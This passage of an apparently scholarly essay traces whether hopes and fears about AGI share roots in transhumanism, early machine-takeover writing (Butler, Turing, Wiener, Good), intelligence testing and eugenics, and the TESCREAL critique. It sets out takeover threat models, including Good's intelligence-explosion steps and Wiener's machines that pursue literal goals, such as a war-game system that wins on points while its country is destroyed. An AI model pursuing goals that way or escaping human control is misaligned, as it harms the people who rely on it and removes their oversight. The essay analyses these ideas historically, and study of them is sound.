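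OpenAI is connected to the network largely through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended the book that summer. Early the next year Sam Altman also recommended it and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and several colleagues announced OpenAI, with Thiel among the backers.

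In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky thinks these companies could kill everyone. But the investments in DeepMind support the claim about its funding, and some of the people who funded the race to AGI had read the warnings and believed them.

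### What historians and sociologists have found

Apolline Taillandier, the political theorist who wrote with Duncan Bell, has studied how transhumanists picture the future. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) takes part of its title from Yudkowsky's essay. It examines mainly American sources from the 1960s onward on cryonics (freezing the dead), nanotechnology and superintelligence, and relates them to the political arguments of their time.

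She found three accounts of how posthumans would come about. In the one she calls Promethean, free individuals use technology to remake themselves. In the spontaneous account, progress emerges from the market, which sorts knowledge better than any planner could. In the scalar account, someone rationally adds up everyone's interests over a very long period, much as Bostrom does when he calculates lost lives. She finds that the three accounts partly conflict, although all of them seem to promise a cosmic future.

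Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers visions from utopia to catastrophe and treats the prevention of existential risk as one of the transhumanist accounts of the future. This supports Torres's claim that the fear of existential risk came from transhumanism, but it complicates the idea of a single inherited doctrine, because More and Bostrom disagree about who should direct technological development. More favours the free market, while Bostrom favours global co-ordination. Her method suits this conclusion because it relies on what prominent authors wrote, but it can reveal much less about their many readers who left no record of their views.

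*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines what the network later became. It covers four areas in which members recruit people and produce knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

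They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether her future work is ethical. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes career advice from the same people and ends up building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads papers her colleagues in the community have posted on making those models safer, and she could do all this without ever having heard of the Extropians.

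This account partly explains how a few mailing lists are connected to today's politicians. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise money as well as ideas. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community through a fund attached to his exchange, FTX, which went bankrupt within the year. The community survived, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Officials in the United States and Europe have turned to them for advice.

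It also suggests that the members' agreement is less independent than one would expect from their numbers, because they learned the question, the method and the likely answer in the same forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues similarly, from closer to the field, that researchers who built their own institutions escaped the faults of academia and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Physicists also learn their methods from one another without making physics unreliable, but the danger is greater in AI forecasting because no one can yet check a prediction of extinction against the result.

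### Shared membership without shared doctrine

There is very good evidence of who knew whom in this network, but people on a mailing list mostly talk to one another because they disagree. In 2004 More proposed a "proactionary principle", which defends the freedom to innovate against excessive caution. Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 and doubted that a single AI would suddenly leave everyone else behind. Goertzel, the author of *A Cosmist Manifesto*, was the Singularity Institute's director of research. In 2010 he published an essay explaining why he rejected the institute's "scary idea" that an AGI would probably destroy humanity unless someone proved it safe.

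*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "distinctly schismatic" and says that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict More's central tenets. Even LessWrong's members had different worries. In the site's 2012 survey, more of them chose an engineered pandemic than an unfriendly AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

Some critics go too far in the other direction and define transhumanism in a way that excludes the fear. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* suggests that anyone who thought the dangers of enhancement technologies outweighed their benefits would contravene the ideology. Yudkowsky fits this definition awkwardly. He thinks that building a superintelligence now would be far worse than never building one, but he still wants people to live as long as they like and settle other stars.

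The accelerationists also have a visible connection to the Extropians. Verdon, who started effective accelerationism, named his computer hardware company Extropic. He very probably knew the older word, but the name is not enough to show which Extropian beliefs he adopted.

The network also does not include everyone who came to study AI risk. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traced how scholars in a neighbouring field came to ask whether machines could deserve moral consideration, partly by searching 270 publications for the names and works that had influenced them. It found about a dozen sources, including animal ethics, law and science fiction. Transhumanism and effective altruism together made up only one. Researchers often seemed unaware of others working on the same question. Several groups could have come to AI risk independently in the same way.

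Hinton seems to have done so. He explained in 2023 that he had become alarmed by comparing brains with the systems he had helped to invent. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it at once, which people cannot do. That argument has no obvious source in *Extropy*, and Hinton had spent most of his career expecting such machines to be much further off. The basic worry also predates the Extropians, since the British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design ever better machines.

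## Earlier warnings about machines, and the argument behind both visions

People were predicting a machine takeover 125 years before the first issue of *Extropy* came out. These early predictions cannot have come from transhumanist circles, so they are a useful test of the claim that the hope and the fear descend from transhumanism or eugenics. Several of the people who made the predictions named the books and stories they had in mind.

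### Butler's letter and Čapek's play

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed in June 1863. He pointed out that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals had evolved, and that usefulness to people played the part of natural selection in their development. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

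He made this sound attractive as well as horrifying. The machines would feel no greed, jealousy or guilt. They would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and humans would probably be better off tame than wild. But he ended by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible only proved that people were already slaves.

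Butler was at least partly joking, and in a second letter two years later he described machines as useful extensions of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machinists and anti-machinists fight a civil war that halves the population, and the winners destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

Butler took the idea from Darwin. He cannot have taken it from eugenics, because Galton did not publish his first article on heredity until 1865. But both men had read *On the Origin of Species*, and both asked what might come after present-day humans. In that sense eugenics and the fear of machines share an origin, though all modern biology shares it too.

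The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are living creatures that a factory makes from artificial flesh. The factory's director promises that within ten years goods will be so plentiful that nobody will be poor or have to work. People stop working and then stop having children. Governments arm the robots to fight wars, and the robots eventually kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

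Čapek wrote in a London magazine in 1923 that the director was right that technology frees people from drudgery, and the builder was right that it demoralises them. He later named an older source, the Jewish legend of the golem, an artificial man made of clay, but said he had noticed the likeness only after finishing the play. The best-known version of the legend is set in Prague, where he lived, so he may well have absorbed it without realising.

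### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in the novel *Erewhon*. His mother recalled that he had been particularly fond of the book in his youth.

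Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. He enjoyed teasing intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable, and in another talk that year he spoke more of humiliation than of death. He said that even if people could keep the machines in their place by switching off the power, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He still called the prospect a danger, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

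Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Butler's prediction seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed it because they assumed a machine could do only what its maker had put into it. His counterexample was a program that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the man who had written it.

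Wiener worried that a machine might act so fast that nobody would understand what it was doing until it was too late to turn it off. He also worried that it would carry out its instructions too literally. The owner of an automatic bottle factory might set it to produce as much as possible and go bankrupt making bottles he couldn't sell. Officers might train a machine on war games, and it might win on points while their country was destroyed. He advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

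Besides Butler, Wiener named the sorcerer's apprentice, the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it because his son has died in a factory accident. Wiener's warning applies even if the machine hates no one and is no more intelligent than people. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* expresses surprise at how much the paper overlaps with the forum's own discussions, which suggests that Wiener was not a standard source there.

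By then the worry had reached the business press. In a Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote that the fear of man-made devices destroying their makers was as old as humanity.

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, and they had talked about thinking machines. Good's lecture for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), contains both visions in one short passage. He said that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science, and nobody would need to work. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

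*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good argued that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He acknowledged science fiction as his source, finding it curious that people so seldom made this point outside the genre.

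In a book excerpt on Gizmodo, the writer James Barrat notes that people who quote Good usually leave out the condition about control. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, ends the quotation just before it. Barrat also found notes from 1998 in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Like Yudkowsky, he went from hope to fear without giving up the idea of an intelligence explosion.

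All of these warnings predate organised transhumanism, but they are not independent. Turing, Wiener and Haldane (in *Daedalus*) all cited Butler, and Good knew Turing. The five writers therefore represent perhaps two or three separate origins.

Later transhumanists took the argument from these earlier writers. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and Yudkowsky has said he found the idea of the singularity in one of Vinge's books as a teenager. Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, included Turing's remark and Good's lecture in a timeline of early warnings. If today's accelerationists and doomers both inherited Good's argument through Vinge, they have a common origin, but that origin is a statistician's reasoning about computers, which the lineage Torres traces from eugenics to AI does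 not explain.

### Bill Joy's conversation with Kurzweil

Joy's call in 2000 to give up some kinds of research is a mixed case. In his Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he dated his unease to the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Joy had thought that conscious robots belonged in science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was telling him they were close. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy went on to read Moravec.

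This is unusually good evidence that a techno-utopian gave someone the techno-apocalyptic fear, because Joy himself said less than two years later that his came from Kurzweil. But Joy also checked the forecast against what he knew, which gave him his own reasons to take it seriously. He had designed computer chips and had expected their progress to slow around 2010. Recent work on molecule-sized electronic parts changed his mind, and he now thought that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

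### Good's argument in steps

Good's reasoning gives a more exact form to the rival explanation, that people reach both visions from the same premises. With a step about power that he left mostly unstated, it runs as follows:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one.
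3. The better machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.
4. Greater intelligence gives greater power to change the world.
5. The machines, or whoever controls them, would therefore have far more power than anyone has today.

Whether these five steps lead to a good or bad future depends on a further premise about whether the machines stay under control. Anyone who accepts the five steps but is unsure about control has grounds for both hope and fear, whatever they have read.

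This explains why the visions resemble each other so closely and why people can move between them quickly. Yudkowsky, Good and Joy kept the same picture of the future when they became afraid. Yudkowsky and Good changed their minds about control, and Joy changed his about how soon the question of control would arise.

The first step of the argument assumes that intelligence is a single ability that machines can have more of, which many critics dispute. The third step leads to an explosion only if the improvements do not shrink too fast. Good called the explosion unquestionable but gave no evidence on this point. Suppose the first machine raises some measure of machine ability by 10 points, and each later improvement is half as big as the last. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20, however long the process continues.

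The fourth step is also open to doubt, since a very intelligent person can still be kept in prison. But Wiener gave one reason to believe it. Romans bought clever Greek slaves because they were useful, and he thought many of these slaves must have ended up managing their masters. People want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, and he did not think they could have both completely.

The premise about control leaves out who is doing the controlling. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects that most writers imagine either a friendly superintelligence or a hostile one, with the best or worst results imaginable, and treat the difference as a technical problem. He traces this way of framing the question to Yudkowsky's work of 2001, although Good had said much the same in 1959. Pueyo, an ecologist who opposes endless economic growth,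 imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem and that superintelligent machines do exactly what an unregulated market rewards. He assumes that the firms that keep the most earnings grow fastest, and writes the earnings they keep as:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is what the firms produce, L is labour and w its wages, K is capital, i is what firms pay capital's owners, δ is wear and tear, and g is tax. Competition pushes firms to raise F and cut everything else, so humans lose almost everything even though nobody has programmed a machine badly. Wages fall to the minimum people need to keep working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. The rich do no better in the end, because a firm that pays its owners nothing can outgrow one that pays them dividends.

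Pueyo's story assumes nearly limitless technology and governments that hardly intervene, so it is not a forecast. It does show that human control of the machines is enough only if the people in control use them for everyone's benefit. It also shows that left-wing economics, with politics very different from the Extropians', can lead to the fear.

Unclear language might also help explain why people take extreme views. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that vague words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy" feed both hopes and fears. An engineer calls a machine autonomous if it works without supervision, while a philosopher may mean that it chooses its own principles. Someone who confuses the two may expect a factory robot to develop ambitions. This confusion probably accounts for some popular alarm, but not for Wiener's, because the bottle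 factory in his version has no ambitions.

### Whether AI will change everything

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute between optimists and pessimists over whether AGI will help or harm humanity obscures a prior disagreement over whether it will transform society at all. They call those who think it will transformationalists and those who doubt it sceptics. On this account, accelerationists and doomers are both transformationalists.

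The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside living bodies, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. Kurzweil thinks progress has been accelerating since the Big Bang. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he used, replies that growth under competition usually follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. But when Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005, he expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, and the figure for the United States is now above 90 per cent.

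The economist Daron Acemoglu, another sceptic, declines to forecast more than ten years ahead. Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of research had been halving about every 13 years, so the number of researchers had to double in that time to keep up the same rate of progress. But this doesn't settle the third step of Good's argument either, because a machine that could do research could be copied for far less than it costs to train a scientist.

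Fisher and Severini conclude that these disagreements are largely philosophical and that some may never be resolved. That is too strong for the question of acceleration, because a company can measure whether its AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones. But Fisher and Severini are right that the sceptics are the real outsiders in this debate, since sceptics think accelerationists and doomers are making the same mistake.

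### Hinton, Bengio and the open letters

Hinton is the clearest case of someone who came to the fear through technical work. He became alarmed in 2023 when he compared brains with digital models. Until then he had expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. It struck him, among other things, that a large language model had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet seemed to know far more than any one person. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's.

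Hinton had heard the transhumanist version of the argument much earlier from Bostrom, its best-known advocate, but had not been persuaded that it was urgent. In a conversation that the New Yorker reported in 2015, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he feared governments would use it to terrorise people. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton also attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and described himself as "mildly depressed". If he is right, temperament may decide which vision a person prefers after accepting the premises.

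Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, was influenced by both existing arguments and ChatGPT. He has written that he had known the arguments about catastrophe for years without taking them to heart, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work, and that ChatGPT changed his mind in early 2023. One of his sources was the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his endorsement of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Bengio praises the book for addressing machines that do what people ask but not what they intend.

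Wiener had raised that problem, and Russell quotes him on it. But Russell also engages with Bostrom and has advised Yudkowsky's institute. Bengio therefore learned about the danger partly from a line of technical writers that predates transhumanism and partly from people in contact with transhumanists, but he did not act until the machines improved.

The two men's agreement would count for more if they hadn't worked in the same small field for decades. Technical knowledge doesn't settle the matter, since LeCun knows the same systems as well as they do and thinks the fear of extinction is unfounded.

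Open letters are a poor guide to how people reached their views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Legg and Tallinn, who had much closer ties to Yudkowsky. The same is true of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. A signature on it is evidence of what a person wants now, but finding out whether transhumanists, technical work or both led them to sign requires looking at their own history.

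### Why people accept the premises

Critics can still ask why people believe these premises. Turing and Good had set out most of the case by 1965, but for decades very few researchers organised their work around it. Those who did were largely in the transhumanist circles of the 1990s.

Fisher and Severini trace present-day confidence about AGI to Vinge, Kurzweil and others who looked forward to the singularity. They say that later writers kept their predecessors' assumptions but dropped the embarrassing vocabulary. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and many may have learned to expect AGI from the same singularity literature, in which case the surveys partly measured that literature's influence, which Bostrom was trying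 to avoid.

This is a serious objection to treating the forecasts as independent evidence. It explains much less about Hinton, who knew of the idea for years but thought the danger was decades away until he saw what the machines could do. It also applies better to predictions about dates than to Good's argument, which does not rely on any historical trend. Good was wrong to think that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, but that mistake does not weaken the steps of his argument.

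Fisher and Severini admit that universities have often dismissed questions about the long-term future of technology without examining them. Turing described a similar disbelief in 1950 as the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He expected to find it mostly among intellectuals, because they valued the power of thinking more than other people did and based their belief in human superiority on it.

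## Measured intelligence, from Galton to AGI

People have not always valued the power of thinking as highly as Turing's intellectuals did. Cave (2020) points out in *The Problem with Intelligence* that eighteenth-century writers put industriousness and frugality first, and that English speakers rarely used the word "intelligence" until the late nineteenth century. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes an older idea of intelligence as something all humans have simply by being human. Galton and his successors instead treated it as a quantity that some people have more of than others.

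Some critics think AI researchers inherited this ranking. Metaviews' *The Hidden Ideology of AI* claims that boosters and doomers both rank minds and tie a person's worth to cognitive performance. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, follows Gebru and Torres in connecting AI safety to the eugenicists' idea of IQ. Neither work shows who passed the idea on, but if the critics are right, eugenics could have influenced both visions by a second route. Optimists would expect a mind far up the scale to solve humanity's problems, while pessimists would expect it to rule or replace humanity.

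### Galton's grades and Spearman's *g*

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton sorted men into sixteen equally spaced grades of natural ability. Without a test, he assumed that ability follows a bell curve, as height does, and judged the top grades by reputation. He put the average ancient Athenian nearly two grades above the average Englishman, and the average African about two grades below. He also put dogs on the scale, and thought the cleverest of them reasoned better than the least able humans.

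The British psychologist Charles Spearman read Galton and began testing children at a village school. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others and to be better at telling musical notes apart. In 1904 he attributed this to a single general factor, which he later called *g*.

Suppose a school gives four tests, and the scores correlate like this:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Musical pitch |
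|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.35 |

All six correlations are positive. In Spearman's theory, each test depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with *g*. If vocabulary correlates with *g* at 0.9, arithmetic at 0.8, puzzles at 0.7 and pitch at 0.5, then vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The same four numbers give the other five correlations, so one factor is enough to describe the whole table.

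But the same table can arise without any general ability, as Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them, with vocabulary using 81 per cent, arithmetic 64, puzzles 49 and pitch 25. Two tests then correlate only because they happen to use some of the same abilities, and the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two proportions. For vocabulary and arithmetic, that is √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72, as in the table, and the other five correlations also match.

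*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates psychometric *g*, a statistic, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes the scores. The evidence for the statistic is very good. Researchers have found it in many populations, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, and it predicts how well people do at school and at work. This evidence does not show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. A third possibility is that abilities help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn arithmetic.

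IQ, the usual summary of such tests, is also a poor scale for measuring minds far more intelligent than ours, because it only ranks people against one another. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and only about 8 billion people are alive. So the scale ends a little above the cleverest humans, and an IQ of 10,000 has no clear meaning.

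### Intelligence tests in eugenic policy

The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special teaching, not to rank everyone else. Lewis Terman of Stanford University, an active eugenicist, published an expanded American version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences". Spearman had eugenic ideas too, and in 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined requiring a minimum score for the right to vote and have children.

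Tests soon affected real decisions. A witness told a Virginia court that Carrie Buck, a young woman, had a mental age of nine, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court approved her sterilisation. Her school records were those of an ordinary pupil. Officials needed one number and a cut-off, so a list of separate strengths and weaknesses would have been much harder to use against her.

During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank "Nordic" Europeans above southern Europeans and black Americans. Cave says Brigham's book contributed to the stricter immigration laws that followed. Historians dispute this. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the record of the 1924 debates and reported that Congress had taken almost no notice of the tests. Herrnstein, who later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, was not neutral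 about testing. Brigham eventually admitted that his racial analysis was baseless.

### Cave on the hopes and fears about AI

Cave thinks this history still affects what people expect of AI. As an example of hope, he cites a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two colleagues wrote that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so magnifying that intelligence might end disease and poverty. Cave replies that civilisation has needed much more than intelligence. Even Galton thought achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability.

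To explain the fear, Cave goes back to Aristotle, who argued that people with more reason are natural masters and people with less are natural slaves. European colonisers later used the same argument to justify conquest. Cave suggests that people who grew up with this idea will expect cleverer machines to enslave them. He adds that the loudest warnings come from affluent white men, whose privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence.

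He offers these as lines of enquiry and openly assumes that the old associations persist. His best evidence is an American study of academic fields, which found fewer women and African Americans in those that prize brilliance, including computer science. The study helps explain who enters a field, but it is only weak evidence of where its members' forecasts come from. His point about white men also needs a comparison with the leading accelerationists, who are mostly affluent white men too but aren't afraid.

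The argument also barely depends on Galton, because if the fear goes back to Aristotle, eugenics is another result of the same ancient idea and need not be the source of the fear.

Cave's account also treats two different claims as one. Aristotle said that people with more reason ought to rule, while Yudkowsky says that a cleverer machine would win. Anyone who agreed with Aristotle should welcome the machine's rule, and a few people seem to. Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans. Doomers side with Musk on this, so they reject the ranking of worth that Metaviews attributes to them.

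### Legg and Hutter's definition

Much better evidence of contact comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Their collection of definitions of intelligence (2007) has 70-odd entries, many from psychologists. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what such definitions had in common. They quoted Binet, Terman and Arthur Jensen, a psychologist notorious for arguing that genes partly explain racial gaps in test scores. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

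They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

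Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full reward in the complicated one and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1,024. A crude learner that gets half the reward in the simple one and nothing in the other scores 1/16, which is 64 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, a very low score.

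The formula draws very little on Spearman's work. It uses no correlations and no population, so an agent would have a score even if no other agent existed and its abilities were unrelated to one another. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ for machines because it compares an individual with a group. They say their measure grew out of Hutter's earlier theory of a perfect learner, which came from decision theory and the mathematics of program length. They may therefore have turned to the psychologists mainly for support.

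The critics are right, though, that the formula puts all minds on a single scale. But the order on that scale depends on how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the ranking is subjective because it depends so heavily on the computer chosen to measure program length. The scale also does not put humans in any particular place. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and thought a person might not do much better than some learning algorithms.

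### The "Sparks" paper and later borrowings

Legg and Hutter also quoted a statement on intelligence signed by 52 experts. The same statement appeared in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a far more famous paper that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2023. The paper claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, showed early signs of AGI. Two weeks later the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2023) pointed out that the paper's definition of intelligence cited a 1997 editorial reprinting the statement.

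The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted "Mainstream Science on Intelligence" in 1994 to answer critics of *The Bell Curve*, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed it. She invited 131 researchers to sign it, and 48 declined. The statement defended, among other things, the view that genes may partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups, a view most scientists in the field now reject.

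So AI researchers took a definition from a document in the dispute over race and IQ at least twice, which is good evidence of contact. But the definition, a "very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning and learning, mentions neither race nor heredity. Bubeck and colleagues could have taken a similar one from the American Psychological Association. They chose a bad authority, because readers could mistake one side's statement for settled science. However, they tested GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and deleting the citation would not change the results.

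Krakauer says that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on humans. This is a little too strong, since *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) discusses Spearman and the psychologists who later divided intelligence into many abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, openly takes its framework from a psychological theory with *g* at the top and narrower abilities below, and one contributor comes from the Institute for Applied Psychometrics. But it mostly uses the list of abilities, scoring each separately and then adding up the scores.

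Psychologists have also tried to apply IQ tests to machines. The editor of the journal *Intelligence* proposed one for Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *AI Evaluation* (2014) shows that the result would have told him little, because a rudimentary program scored 108 on one IQ test, above the human average, and 59 on another.

A general factor can also appear in machines' test scores. Krakauer analysed the scores of 39 language models on 14 standard AI tests as if they were pupils' exam results. On the eight tests with enough data, every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. This doesn't show that the models share one underlying ability, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything and companies train them on much of the same text. The factor also seemed to explain less of the variation once developers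 built models specialised for reasoning, falling from 92 per cent to 64 per cent, but the second figure comes from only four models.

### Whether either vision needs a single scale

The usual story about AI uses a single scale. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes machines in this story as first below human level, then briefly equal to it, and then above it. Yudkowsky has drawn such a scale as a line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein marked on it. It resembles Galton's scale, which included dogs, but Galton wanted to show that people differ enormously. Yudkowsky put the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, to argue that a machine could pass through the whole human range very quickly.

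That argument about speed is weaker if intelligence can't be measured along a single line. If intelligence has many parts, a machine could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others for years, with no single moment when it overtook them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends this view. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that any way of reducing it to one number would be arbitrary.

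Neither vision requires a single score for intelligence. Suppose power depends mainly on hacking, persuasion and scientific research, and that a machine scores 9, 8 and 9 on these while the best human organisation scores 6, 7 and 5. The machine is ahead however much weight each skill gets, even if it fails at unrelated tasks such as folding clothes. If it scored only 4 on research, which of them was ahead would depend on how much each skill mattered, and people could usefully argue about that. The hopeful vision requires even less, since a machine could cure cancer without being good at persuasion. Good's premise about a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual work also rests on a task-by-task comparison.

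Another objection is that intelligence may be worth less than both camps suppose. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence and that mass extinctions have not spared the cleverer species. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence always helps a species survive, but it does not answer the doomers. Bacteria may well outlast humans, but humans have still wiped out many other species within a few centuries. The paper also says that general intelligence creates existential threats to the species that has it, and most doomers would agree.

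Spearman's scale matters much more to proposals for making humans cleverer. Some companies now offer to predict the IQ of embryos, using genetic studies of test scores and schooling. Yudkowsky has suggested using a halt in AI development to raise human intelligence until people can solve the alignment problem. His remedy is close to Julian Huxley's answer to the "shortage of brains", though he may not mean choosing embryos and does not say that cleverer people are worth more. Anyone who tried it would need a way to measure whether it had worked.

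## The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Gebru and Torres think that many people who want to build AGI inherited their values from eugenics, and that this inheritance helps explain why companies are trying to build it. They published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarizes the thesis. It traces the values behind much of the effort to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and says that prejudices such as racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

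Their argument has five premises:

1. The seven movements in the acronym form one bundle.
2. The bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics.
3. Discriminatory attitudes came down with it.
4. The bundle drives much of the effort to build AGI.
5. Accelerationists and doomers are two factions within it.

### Whether the seven movements form one bundle

The first four letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence to transform the world, and most of them look forward to it. The other three movements are less obviously about posthumans. Rationalists, the community around LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations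 in ethics.

In Truthdig, Torres compares these movements to suburbs that have spread until nobody can find the borders between them. Each new movement grew out of earlier ones, and the same people were involved in several of them. Old mailing lists and websites confirm this for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so Gebru and Torres did not make up the connection.

Ozy Brennan objects, more convincingly, that Torres confuses what people believe with the premises of the conversations they take part in. An effective altruist may accept the arguments for worrying about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Some effective altruists work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

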